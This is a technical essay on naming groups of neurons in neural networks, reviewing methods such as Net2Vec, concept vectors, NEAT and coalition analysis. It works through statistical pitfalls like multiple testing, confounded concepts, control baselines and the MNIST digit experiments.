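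In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi tested small groups of filters. They ranked the filters by absolute weight for a concept, kept the top few, and trained a new classifier on those alone. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, average accuracy stopped improving at about 50 filters for most types of concept and about 15 for scenes. Segmentation needed about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Based on these results, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used 16 filters for its sparse version of Net2Vec.

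They chose their filters for the concept, whereas a coalition's members are fixed before anyone proposes a name. Their procedure therefore gives a rough upper limit on how accurately a group of the same size can detect the concept. If random groups of 28 neurons detect "medical advice" with 60 percent accuracy, the coalition with 75 percent and the 28 highest-weighted neurons with 95 percent, the coalition contains some information about medical advice, but the highest-weighted neurons detect it much better.

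Fong and Vedaldi found that the weighted combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 85 to 90 percent of concepts in classification, depending on the layer, and for 76 to 92 percent in segmentation. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 classification failures were for concepts with at most 20 positive training images, so the combination had probably overfitted. Anyone testing a coalition on a concept with so few examples should expect the same problem.

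Many filters were the best single filter for several concepts. One filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently by detecting the torso of a grazing animal. About 15 percent of the filters in the first layer were each the best for segmenting at least 20 concepts. In the later layers, many filters were not the best for any concept. A coalition could also detect several concepts, so a researcher should record all of them, not only the one it detects best.

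### The group's average activation

The method that Chowdhury and colleagues used replaces the group with one number per input, the members' average activation

$$\bar a_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}a_i(x)$$

and correlates it with a score $f_c(x)$ for the concept. The squared correlation $R^2$ measures the match. The score can be a label (1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise), a quantity that someone can calculate, or the dot product of the layer's activations with a CAV.

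The last choice is risky because the group's own neurons contribute to the dot product. If all the neurons vary independently with equal variance, and the members have equal weights, the $R^2$ between the group's average and the CAV's score equals the weight share. The two methods would then seem to confirm each other independently while measuring the same thing. A score based on labels for new examples avoids this.

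Chowdhury and colleagues needed no labels for their feature-alignment test because they used search-engine statistics from MSLR, a public dataset for training ranking systems. These include how many of the query's words a passage contains and how often they occur. They measured activations on query–passage pairs from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks and gave each coalition the score of its best match, $R^2(C)=\max_j \mathrm{Corr}^2(\bar a_C, f_j)$, where $\bar a_C$ is the coalition's average activation and $f_j$ is one of the statistics. Because the correlation is squared, a coalition whose average activation falls as query-term coverage rises can match as well as one whose average rises. The table shows the ranges over the three models.

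| Grouping | Covered query term ratio | Term frequency divided by length | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.05–0.06 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.06–0.07 |
| K-means | 0.11–0.13 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.14–0.16 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Coalitions from OCA | 0.41–0.45 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Coalitions from PAS | 0.58–0.63 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.63–0.67 |

The column headings are the tasks the models learned, and the matched statistic can be any on the list. Choosing the best match from the list explains little of the difference. On 430 independent pairs, the best of 50 unrelated statistics would typically reach an $R^2$ of about 0.014. Random groups scored higher, perhaps because most neurons respond slightly to a general feature such as passage length, or because pairs that share a query are not independent.

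The test supports the claim that coalitions follow search statistics much more closely than clusters do, but it is weaker as a way of naming any particular coalition. Chowdhury and colleagues report averages over coalitions and mention query-term coverage, IDF (how rare a word is) and BM25 (a standard relevance formula) as examples, but they don't list which coalition matched which statistic. Hundreds of coalitions could have matched the same one. Many of the statistics are also near-duplicates. For queries of the same length, the number and ratio of covered words differ only by a constant factor, so which one matches better may be arbitrary. Reporting the second-best match from a different family of statistics would show how specific a name is.

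On the first task, most coalitions may have matched a statistic other than the covered query term ratio, which the model had learned to output. A regression that used all the coalition averages together predicted that ratio with an $R^2$ of 0.43, while a typical single coalition matched its best statistic at about 0.6. If that statistic had been the covered query term ratio, the regression should have done at least as well, unless it transferred badly from its training data in MS MARCO to TREC.

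Averaging a coalition's activations can cancel out neurons that respond in opposite directions, and a plain correlation can miss a concept that corresponds to the middle of a neuron's activation range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that the activations of important neurons in language models often form a separate, roughly bell-shaped cluster for each concept, with little overlap. Suppose a coalition's average activation is 0 on ordinary text, 1 on legal text and 2 on medical text, and all three are equally common. An average of 1 identifies legal text perfectly, but the correlation between the average and "legal" is zero because the other texts lie equally far above and below.

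### Two neurons that a linear method can miss

A group of neurons can determine a concept exactly and still fail every linear test. For example, two independent neurons might each be equally likely to be on (1) or off (0), so all four combinations are equally common.

Suppose the concept is "both on", which is true a quarter of the time. Its covariance with one neuron is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The neuron's variance is 1/4 and the concept's is 3/16, so the squared correlation is

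$$\frac{(1/8)^2}{(1/4)(3/16)}=\frac13$$

The average of the two neurons has the same covariance with the concept but a variance of only 1/8, which gives

$$\frac{(1/8)^2}{(1/8)(3/16)}=\frac23$$

The pair is therefore a better match than either neuron. A classifier can identify the concept in every case by checking whether the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.5, but the $R^2$ is below 1 because the average takes three values (0, 0.5 and 1) and the concept takes only two.

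Now suppose the concept is "exactly one on". The concept is true half the time whether neuron 1 is on or off, so neuron 1 has zero correlation with it, and so does neuron 2. The average of the two neurons also has zero correlation with the concept, since the average is 0.5 when the concept is true and either 0 or 1, with equal probability, when the concept is false.

No linear boundary separates the cases either. A classifier would need $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$ to be positive, and $b$ and $w_1+w_2+b$ to be negative. Adding the first two gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and adding the other two gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$, which is a contradiction. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, even though the two activations together determine whether the concept is present.

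The table adds a third concept, "both the same". It also shows the interaction score $\Delta_{ij}$ that each concept would produce, assuming that the model outputs 1 when the concept is true and 0 otherwise, and that ablating a neuron switches it off.

| Concept | $R^2$ of one neuron | $R^2$ of the average | Best linear accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Average interaction score |
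|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1/3 | 2/3 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Exactly one on | 0 | 0 | 75% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Both the same | 0 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |

"Both the same" has the highest interaction score, so a method that looks for cooperating neurons would choose this pair before the "both on" pair. But the average activation and the difference of means would not reveal the concept, because each neuron is on half the time whether the concept is true or false. Searching for synergy can therefore favour groups that a concept vector cannot name. For "exactly one on", the score is negative, and the method would treat the neurons as substitutes. OCA would give the pair a score of zero in all three cases because the neurons' activations are uncorrelated.

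Nobody knows how common such groups are in real models. Later layers take weighted sums of a block's output, which favours concepts that are linear in the activations, but a neuron in the next layer can still respond to a combination like "both the same". Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that their own method is limited to linear combinations.

A simple fix for small groups is to give the classifier the products of the activations as extra inputs. "Exactly one on" equals $a_1+a_2-2a_1a_2$, so a classifier that also receives $a_1a_2$ detects it perfectly. Each layer has about 100 two-neuron coalitions, which need one product each. But the average coalition has 28 neurons and therefore 378 products, so the classifier would need many more examples to avoid overfitting.

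### Sensitivity with the rest of the vector set to zero

Masked sensitivity adapts the TCAV idea. The researcher takes the concept vector $v$, sets every entry outside the coalition to zero, and calculates how the output changes for a small step along what remains:

$$S_C(x)=\sum_{i\in C}v_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g_i}(x)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network after this layer, up to the model's score, and $g_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. If a relevance model's sensitivity to "query-term coverage" is 0.5 on some query–passage pair, and the entries for one coalition's neurons contribute 0.3 of that 0.5, the coalition accounts for 60 percent of the sensitivity. Each neuron belongs to exactly one coalition, so the coalitions' contributions add up to the full sensitivity. Some contributions can be negative, so a single coalition's contribution can exceed the total.

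The other methods only relate a group's activations to a concept. This method also includes the output, so it can distinguish a coalition that carries query-term coverage and affects the ranking from one that carries it but does not affect the ranking. But like the TCAV score, it does not show that the network uses the concept.

Sensitivity has to be measured at the model's real output. The layer-local score that Chowdhury and colleagues define has a constant gradient, $w\cdot d_i$, for neuron $i$. Every input would therefore have the same sensitivity, and the share of inputs with positive sensitivity would always be 0 or 1.

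Adding up separate contributions also misses cooperation between neurons, which is the reason for grouping them. Suppose the output is 1 only when two neurons are both on, and 0 otherwise. When both are off, a small increase in either changes nothing, so both gradients and the masked sensitivity are zero. But switching both on would raise the output from 0 to 1. A longer step along the masked vector, like the fixed-length step Pfau and colleagues used for whole vectors, would detect this.

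A coalition can also have a high masked sensitivity because the output responds strongly to its members whatever the concept. Two comparisons help rule this out. The first applies the same concept vector to random groups of the same size, and the second applies vectors learned from shuffled labels to the same coalition. A coalition that stands out only in the first comparison is influential, but there is no reason to give it this concept's name.

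### Starting from a concept or from a neuron's favourite inputs

In *NEAT*, Kavuri and colleagues use a vector to select neurons. To build a vector for hate speech, they ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through GPT-2 large, a 36-layer language model, and averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens and comments. They did not subtract an average for ordinary comments, so the vector contains whatever Wikipedia comments have in common as well as anything specific to hate.

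They fed this vector into the model as if it were the embedding of a word. They then switched off each MLP neuron in turn and calculated the effect on a list of hate-related words:

$$E=\sum_{t}\bigl|\log p_{\text{off}}(t)-\log p(t)\bigr|$$

To keep the calculation short, the procedure sends the changed layer's output directly to the model's final output step, skipping the layers in between. The neurons with the largest $E$ are the "concept neurons". The procedure needs one pass per neuron, while earlier methods needed one for each neuron on each example.

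After removing the top ten neurons for hate, Kavuri and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences from the same sample of 2,000. The average log-probability of the correct token was −12.2. Removing neurons chosen by a rival method, which scores neurons on one sentence at a time, gave −10.9. A model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score −10.8, so removing the top ten neurons left the model worse than a uniform guess. This looks like general damage to prediction. Testing ordinary sentences would have shown whether the damage was specific to hate, but the experiment included none.

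Kavuri and colleagues' experiment on gender is better because it includes a contrast. The score for a "male" neuron is its effect on masculine words minus its effect on feminine words. The model read 400 short biographies, and they measured its accuracy by comparing the probabilities it gave to masculine and feminine next words. Removing one male neuron reduced accuracy on men's biographies from 98.4 to 69.2 percent. Removing eleven reduced it to 5.0 percent, while accuracy on women's biographies rose from 95.1 to 99.2 percent. Removing one female neuron reduced accuracy on women's biographies to 13.9 percent and left accuracy on men's at 97.6 percent.

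These effects are large and selective, but the test is a choice between two sets of words, so a neuron that only promotes "he" and "his" would produce the same pattern. Kavuri and colleagues call the neurons male- and female-stereotypical, but a name like "promotes masculine words" would be safer. They write in their appendix that the neurons they removed connect people with gendered pronouns and do not merely store bias.

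K-means grouped the neurons by their response to the concept vector. In the most extreme setting, removing whole groups reduced accuracy to 16.8 percent for men and 9.7 percent for women. If a model ignored the biographies, its two accuracies would add up to 100 percent, whichever gender it favored. The actual total of about 27 percent means the model usually chose the wrong gender, which suggests that it could still detect gender or that the scoring differed from the description.

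*NEAT* always returns neurons, however poor the concept vector is, because it selects those with the highest scores. A researcher could connect its results to coalitions by checking whether the selected neurons belong to the same one. If eleven neurons are selected from a layer of 14,000 that consists of coalitions of 28, at least two will share a coalition by chance about one time in ten, and more often if some coalitions are very large.

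In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) went in the opposite direction, from a neuron to several concepts. They studied a late, 2,048-unit layer of the image network Inception V3. For each unit, they collected the 100 images that activated it most from a pool of 130 images per ImageNet class. They clustered these images by the activations of the whole layer and discarded outliers and clusters of fewer than five images. They then averaged the activation vectors in each remaining cluster and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept vector.

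Unit 35 responded strongly to apples and to sports scenes, and the method gave it one vector for each. Unit 16 responded to elliptical shapes and received a single vector. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, and its number of vectors depended on a distance threshold that the researchers set. A strict threshold separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes, and a looser one merged them.

Eight people, three of them experts, judged images that matched the vectors for the first eight units. They always found the image that did not belong, and they agreed with the proposed labels in 97 percent of cases, which appears to mean one disagreement in 32 answers. The images therefore had clear themes, but the sample is small. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that images in a cluster were much closer to the cluster's vector than to the unit's own axis. This is weak evidence, because an average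 is always likely to be closer to its members than one axis out of 2,048.

The same procedure would work for a coalition. A researcher would take the inputs that produce the coalition's highest average activation, sort them into clusters, and propose a name for each cluster. This would show when a coalition responds to two unrelated things, in which case a single best match would give a misleading name. But like *NEAT*, the procedure builds vectors without negative examples, so the researcher would need to subtract the average of other inputs to see what is specific to each cluster.

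### Counting the tests

Testing 50 concepts against each of a layer's 500 coalitions takes 25,000 tests. If no coalition carries any of the concepts, testing at the usual 5 percent level would still produce about 1,250 false names. If the tests are also independent, about 92 percent of coalitions would have at least one false name. The experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues cover eight layers, which at the same numbers per layer would mean 200,000 tests and about 10,000 false names per model.

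Several corrections are available, and they differ in cost and strictness:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. Each name then needs a p-value below 0.000002, and the chance of even one false name is at most 5 percent. With random groups as the comparison, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+R)$, so each test needs about 500,000 of them.
- **Testing only the best match** reduces the number of tests. For each coalition, the researcher finds the highest score over all 50 concepts, and does the same for every random group. This leaves 500 tests, a threshold of 0.0001 and about 10,000 random groups per coalition size. It also allows for the overlap between similar concepts, which Bonferroni ignores.
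- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the share of false names among those accepted. The researcher sorts the p-values and accepts the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/25{,}000$. To accept 300 names, the 300th p-value must be at most 0.0006. Chance alone would produce about 15 values that small, which is 5 percent of 300.
- **A fresh sample** separates choosing from testing. The researcher picks each coalition's best concept on half the data and tests only that concept on the other half, which again leaves 500 tests to correct for.

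Testing only the best match is most suitable for coalitions, since a researcher would choose a name the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues already gave random groups the same choice of statistics, but they reported the average for each method. A test for each coalition would show which of the 500 matches are stronger than chance.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many examples such a search requires. Their theory covers any number that a network computes from an input, including a combination of neurons, so it would also apply to a coalition's average activation. If the researcher turns the activation into "on" or "off" and measures how often it agrees with the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured agreement is within

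$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true value for all $m$ concepts at once, given $N$ independent examples. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one concept, 6.2 for 50 concepts and 8.3 for 25,000 combinations. The cost of a longer list is modest because $m$ appears inside a logarithm.

Rare concepts require many more examples. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that an input with the concept produces a higher activation than one without it. With 1,000 examples and 50 concepts, the margin of error is 0.12 if the concept occurs in half the examples and 0.62 if it occurs in 1 percent of them. A margin of 0.62 is useless because the AUROC only ranges from 0 to 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

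When a concept is rare, agreement differs little between good and bad matches. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept occurs in one input out of 1,000 and the neuron is on for 5 percent of inputs. The neuron agrees with the concept 95 percent of the time, but the concept is present in only 1.8 percent of the inputs that turn the neuron on. A neuron that never turned on would agree with the concept 99.9 percent of the time.

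Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the examples many times and reporting a set of possible concepts for each neuron. For a coalition, reporting a set such as "query-term coverage or term frequency" would be more accurate than naming one concept when the data are insufficient to tell them apart.

A name can be statistically significant and still be a poor description. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports labels for 64 neurons in an image network. Thirty-two neurons were active on at least 80 percent of the images that fit their label, and 29 of these also responded significantly more strongly to those images than to others at the 5 percent level. Chance would explain only one or two of the 29. But one neuron labeled "snowy mountain" was active on 95 percent of images of snowy mountains and also on 53 percent of other images.

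Corrections for multiple tests also assume that the comparison groups represent chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because the analysis ran many tests without correction. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, since a complete analysis can return an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism. It suggests treating interpretability claims as statistical claims about causes. For coalitions, a direct check is to run the whole procedure, from forming the groups to naming them, on a network that cannot have learned the concept.

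Chowdhury and colleagues did this for their digit network. They ranked 10,000 test images by a coalition's average activation, took the top 128, and measured how well these images fitted a shape template and what share showed the most common digit. In the third layer, coalitions in the trained network scored 0.42 for shape and 0.88 for the share of one digit. The same procedure gave 0.17 and 0.20 in a network with random weights, and 0.19 and 0.23 in one trained on shuffled labels, so it does not find clear groups in every network.

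But the two scores support different kinds of names. A coalition that responds equally to the loops in 0 and 8 would have a digit share of about 0.5, so an average of 0.88 suggests that most coalitions follow a single digit rather than a stroke shared by several digits. For the language models, Chowdhury and colleagues compared coalitions with random groups and clusters inside the trained network, but did not repeat the search in an untrained network.

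## How a concept can be imposed on a coalition

A concept is imposed on a coalition when the name passes its test because of the analyst's choices and not because the network uses the concept. The worry that any match between neurons and a human concept could be of this kind rests on a short argument:

1. The analyst chooses which concepts to test.
2. The test returns the best match among them.
3. A good match can arise even if the network does not use the concept.
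4. A good match alone therefore does not justify a name.

### How far the argument holds

Concept vectors depend on the analyst, who has to choose the examples. Methods that start from the neurons also depend on the analyst's choices. O'Mahony and colleagues, for instance, sorted the images that most strongly activated a unit into clusters before anyone named them, but the analyst still chose the pool of images. A dataset without Portuguese can't show that a group of neurons responds to Portuguese plurals.

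The formula that Chowdhury and colleagues use names every coalition after the highest-scoring concept on a list, even if that score is low. A researcher could instead set a minimum score and leave coalitions below it unnamed. A paper that named 200 of a layer's 500 coalitions would be more believable than one that named them all.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that a coalition can match a concept the network doesn't use. This can happen by chance, and corrections for the number of tests deal with that. It can also happen because the coalition responds to something that tends to occur together with the concept.

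Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the name is taken to mean. If "query-term coverage" means only that the coalition's average activation rises with query-term coverage on web-search passages, a good match on new passages is enough. Most readers will assume the stronger meaning, that this coalition is how the model keeps track of query-term coverage, which requires much more evidence.

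The usual defence of supervised names is that choosing a concept in advance makes the name a hypothesis that can fail, and some do. Kim and colleagues found that "dotted" scored high for zebras but did not pass their significance test, and in the coalition experiments no concept on the list matched random groups of neurons well. Checking a name on new data also exposes chance matches.

But new data from the same source will contain the same confounds. Suppose a search proposes 1,000 names, of which 100 are true. The test accepts 90 of the true names and, because of confounds, 180 of the 900 false ones, so only a third of the accepted names are true. If the researcher repeated the test on fresh data from the same source, most of those 180 false names would pass again. If the researcher instead collects examples that separate the concept from its likely confounds, and this second test accepts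 90 percent of the remaining true names and 5 percent of the false ones, 81 true names and 9 false ones are left, which justifies some confidence in a name that passes.

### Missing and confounded concepts

If the right concept is not on the list, the coalition will be named after the closest concept that is. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest in their introduction that coalitions might represent abstract features such as "semantic overlap", but they used a different kind of statistic to name them. Query-term coverage and BM25, for example, depend on the words that the query and the passage share. The query "cheap flights" and a passage about "low-cost air fares" overlap in meaning but have no words in common.

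Passages that overlap with a query in meaning usually share words with it too. Suppose that a coalition tracked overlap in meaning perfectly, and that this overlap had a correlation of 0.78 with query-term coverage. The coalition would then match coverage with an $R^2$ of 0.61, the average for the best coalitions. If we named the coalition for query-term coverage, we could not tell from the score that the name was wrong.

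One remedy is to look at the inputs where the coalition's activity least matches its name. If the coalition is highly active on many passages with low coverage, and most of these are paraphrases of the query, the list lacked the right concept. If the mismatched inputs have nothing in common, noise is a better explanation. Another remedy is to write passages that paraphrase the query without using any of its words.

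Confounds come from the examples, so the same coalition can get different names on different data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained their models on a version of MS MARCO that includes "hard negatives", irrelevant passages that search methods had ranked highly. One of the methods was BM25, so many of these passages share words with the query. For some tests, they sampled ten passages per query from a neural search system's top 200 results. Nearly all of those passages are probably on topic.

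Coverage and relevance would be hard to tell apart among random pairs of queries and passages, because a typical passage has neither. They are easier to tell apart among hard negatives. A coalition that tracks relevance could therefore match coverage well in one collection and poorly in another. Researchers could name each coalition on two collections built differently and keep only the names that are the same on both.

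### Names that are too broad to fail

Astral Codex Ten's popular guide *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a combination of neurons in a 512-neuron network that seemed to represent "God". Closer inspection might show that a feature like this also activates on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. One could widen the name to "reverence", and then widen it again for the next exception.

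Methods that use only the most activating inputs encourage this. Suppose a coalition is active on 5 of 100 passages, and all five are about health. Of the 100 passages, 40 are about health, and six of those give doses of a medicine. The coalition is active on four of those six.

| Name | Active passages that fit the name | Passages fitting the name that are active |
|---|---|---|
| "Health" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 40 |
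| "Doses of a medicine" | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

The name "doses of a medicine" leads to only three wrong predictions, two false alarms and one miss. "Health" does better in the middle column, but someone who relied on that name would expect the coalition to be active on 35 passages where it is inactive.

Adding alternatives can also make a name too broad. "Cat faces or car fronts" fits a neuron that responds to both, and if the neuron also responds to foxes, a researcher can add "or foxes". Enough additions would make a name fit any set of responses. Each one improves the fit to inputs already seen but doesn't help predict the response to unfamiliar ones. A researcher should therefore settle on the wording of a name before looking at the test inputs.

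### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

A classifier can succeed because of its own flexibility and not because of anything the network learned. Researchers measure this with control tasks, in which they give the inputs arbitrary labels and train the same kind of classifier to predict them. In a control task for words, each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so a classifier can score well on new sentences by memorizing words. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a classifier trained on 28 neurons detects "formal writing" with 85 percent accuracy and the same kind of classifier learns arbitrary labels with 80 percent accuracy, the selectivity is only 5 points, and the 85 percent is weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

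For query–passage pairs, the equivalent would be a random label for each query. This matters because the test set that Chowdhury and colleagues describe for the two statistics tasks contains only 43 queries, with ten passages each. Some search statistics depend mostly on the query. For instance, the total rarity of the query's words is the same for all ten passages. If a coalition's activation also depends mostly on the query, the test effectively has 43 observations rather than 430. The best of 50 unrelated statistics would then typically reach an $R^2$ of about 0.14 by chance, which is ten times the value for independent pairs and roughly what the ordinary clusters scored. The best coalitions scored 0.55 to 0.67, still far above that level.

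Networks with random weights are another baseline. They have learned nothing, but they preserve much of the information in their input. A linear classifier can identify about nine in ten handwritten digits from the raw pixels, and it would still do well if a random network scrambled them first. Similarly, the summary scores that researchers commonly report for sparse autoencoders often don't show whether the features reflect learned computation. One possible reason is that text itself has many sparse, overlapping features, and random weights largely preserve this structure.

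The average activation of a coalition is less exposed to this problem than a concept vector. The average has no weights to fit, so it can't be tuned to a combination of neurons that happens to separate the examples. A concept vector fitted to a coalition has one weight per neuron, which gives it more ways to separate the examples even in a network that learned nothing. Anyone who carries out the naming proposal therefore needs the random-network baseline more than Chowdhury and colleagues did.

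For fine-tuned models, the same neurons before fine-tuning are a more informative baseline. Suppose a coalition's average matches query-term coverage with an $R^2$ of 0.60 after fine-tuning and 0.55 before. The name would then mostly describe what the pretrained model already did. If the $R^2$ had been 0.10 before, fine-tuning would have created or greatly strengthened the match. Chowdhury and colleagues restored the old weights for their ablations, so they could have made this comparison, but they do not report it.

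Even if a concept can be matched in an untrained network, the trained network may still use it, because training can make use of information that random weights would have passed on anyway. These baselines test whether learning is needed to explain a match, so a name that fails them may still be true, but the match can't be the evidence for it.

### A list that contains the trained target

On two of the three tasks, the models learned to output a search statistic, either the covered query term ratio or the frequency of the query's words divided by the passage's length. Both statistics are almost certainly on the MSLR list that supplied the names. Chowdhury and colleagues cite the same collection of ranking datasets when defining them, include both among the MSLR statistics in a chart of earlier probing results, and never mention removing them.

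A coalition can match a concept well without having any specific function. The network's output on the first task follows the covered query term ratio, so any coalition that strongly affects the output will tend to correlate with the ratio too. If the coalition's average has a correlation of 0.8 with the output, the output has a correlation of 0.95 with the ratio, and the coalition has no other link to the ratio, its correlation with the ratio will be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The $R^2$ is then 0.58, about the level reported for that task. In that case, "raises the score" would be as good a name for the coalition as "covered query term ratio".

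Random groups cannot reveal this because they have little effect on the output. A better comparison would use groups that affect the output as much as the coalition does. Researchers could also remove the part of the coalition's activation that the output predicts and check whether the remainder still follows the statistic.

The third task, ranking by relevance, is partly protected because relevance is not one of the statistics. But ranking datasets include BM25 and query-term coverage because they help predict relevance, so a coalition that raises the relevance score could match one of them because both are related to relevance.

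Using a known target also means the experiment can serve as a check on the naming method. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that they chose the two statistics to make the models easier to interpret. A model that outputs the covered query term ratio must represent it somewhere, so a good naming method ought to find it. However, a match doesn't show how the model reaches its answer. That would require a name for an intermediate step, such as "this word of the passage also occurs in the query" or "number of words in the query".

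The check would require counting how many coalitions matched each statistic in each model. If coalitions matched the covered query term ratio mainly in the models trained on it, and word frequency mainly in the models trained on that, the names would reflect what each model had learned. If the same statistic matched the most coalitions in every model, the names would probably reflect the passages. Chowdhury and colleagues publish only averages, so the count can't be made from their published results.

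Removing the two targets from the list would not be enough, because near-copies would remain. Chowdhury and colleagues call the frequency target a mean, but the formula in their appendix adds up the frequencies of the query's words and divides by the passage's length, without dividing by the number of words in the query. For a three-word query whose words occur three times in total in a 50-word passage, the formula gives 0.06, while the mean would be 0.02. MSLR has separate entries for the sum and the mean. Whichever one the models learned, a coalition could match the other almost as well, and its label would depend on a small difference in $R^2$.

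### The coalition that responds to 0 and 8

The digit experiment tests names on shapes that anyone can see. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network maps the 784 pixels of an image to a residual stream of 256 entries, which passes through four gated blocks like those in a language model but without attention, then through a normalisation step and a linear classifier. It classified 98.8 percent of the test images correctly.

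At each layer they treated the 256 entries as players and ran the coalition method with the same group sizes as before, but sampled 80,000 groups. They measured each coalition's digit purity, which is the share of its top 128 images that show the most common digit among them. They also measured digit selectivity, the gap between the coalition's average activation on the digit with its highest average activation and on the digit with the second highest. The table gives averages over the second to fourth layers.

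| Grouping | Accuracy lost after ablating one group (percentage points) | Digit purity | Digit selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| K-means | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Coalitions from OCA | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Coalitions from PAS | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

A separate score measured shape using six templates (a bar at the top, a bar at the bottom, a vertical stem on the left or right, a loop in the centre and a diagonal stroke). For each template, an edge detector was run over the corresponding region of each image and the result was averaged. A coalition's score is the highest average that any template reached over the coalition's top images. In the third layer, the PAS coalitions scored 0.42 and hierarchical clusters 0.29, while the two control networks, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels,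 scored below 0.2.

The researchers then named selected coalitions by looking at their top images. They describe one as a 0/8 group for loops, another as a 3/7 group for a bar at the top, a third as a 3/5/6 group for an S-shaped curve, and a fourth as responding almost only to the digit 7.

Chowdhury and colleagues list 0, 6, 8 and 9 as digits that contain a central loop, so the label "loop" seems not to fit the coalition's top images, which are overwhelmingly 0s and 8s. The 6s and 9s may activate the coalition less strongly because their loops sit lower or higher. The average activation for each digit would show whether they do. The researchers calculated these averages but report only the gap between the top two.

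"0 or 8" is an accurate summary of the top images, but it is a list with an "or" in it and explains nothing about why the two digits belong together. A third possibility is that the coalition responds to an outline that is closed from the top of the digit to the bottom, which is true of 0 and 8 and not of 6 or 9. New images would separate the three names:

| Image | "0 or 8" | "Loop" | "Closed from top to bottom" |
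|---|---|---|---|
| A 6 or a 9 | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A 0 with a gap in its side | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A small ring in the centre | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

So far the images fit "0 or 8" and "closed from top to bottom" better than "loop", but nobody has run the comparison that would decide between the first two. "Loop" seems to have been chosen because it was one of the six templates. The S-shaped coalition has the opposite problem, because its name draws on a combined "diagonal and curve" template although the six include no curve. The researchers apparently extended the list after seeing the images.

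The shape score adds little independent support. A coalition whose top images are all 7s will score well on the bar template, because every 7 has a bar at the top, even if the coalition responds to the 7 as a whole. Chowdhury and colleagues report both shape score and digit purity for four settings in the third layer: PAS coalitions, hierarchical clusters and the two control networks. In all four, the shape score is within 0.01 of 0.10 plus 0.36 times the digit purity. Although there are only four points, they suggest that the shape score mostly reflects digit purity. A test for shapes would compare images of the same digit with and without the stroke, such as 7s written with a long or a short bar.

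Digit purity also favours the wrong kind of name. A perfect loop detector that responded equally to 0, 6, 8 and 9 would have a purity of about 0.25, while a group that responded only to 7 would have a purity of 1. A stroke shared by several digits is the sort of reusable part that could help to explain how a network recognises digits, but purity scores it lower than a group that reproduces one of the ten answers the network learned to give. As with the covered query term ratio, the only concepts available are the training targets.

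The labels may have influenced the analysis even earlier. The interaction score needs a single number, but the network has ten outputs, and the researchers do not say in the appendix which one they used. If they used the score of the correct digit, the labels helped to choose the groups.

Purity averages 0.86 across coalitions, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a coalition split evenly between two digits would be four standard deviations below the average. Unless one digit dominates each of them, the loop, bar and S-curve coalitions are unusual, and the coalition for the digit 7 is typical. In this experiment, the method found coalitions for single digits and occasionally one that several digits share.

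### A neuron with two names

The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one with unrelated meanings, comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, now at the AI start-up Goodfire, argues in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026) that he and his co-authors misread the neuron. He writes that it detects a V shape, which is found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle.

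Unlike the old name, the new one predicts the neuron's responses to things other than cats and cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that round shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The lack of response to the shell fits the new name well. "Pointed objects" is a worse name than "V-shaped outline" because many people would call a dobermann's face pointed.

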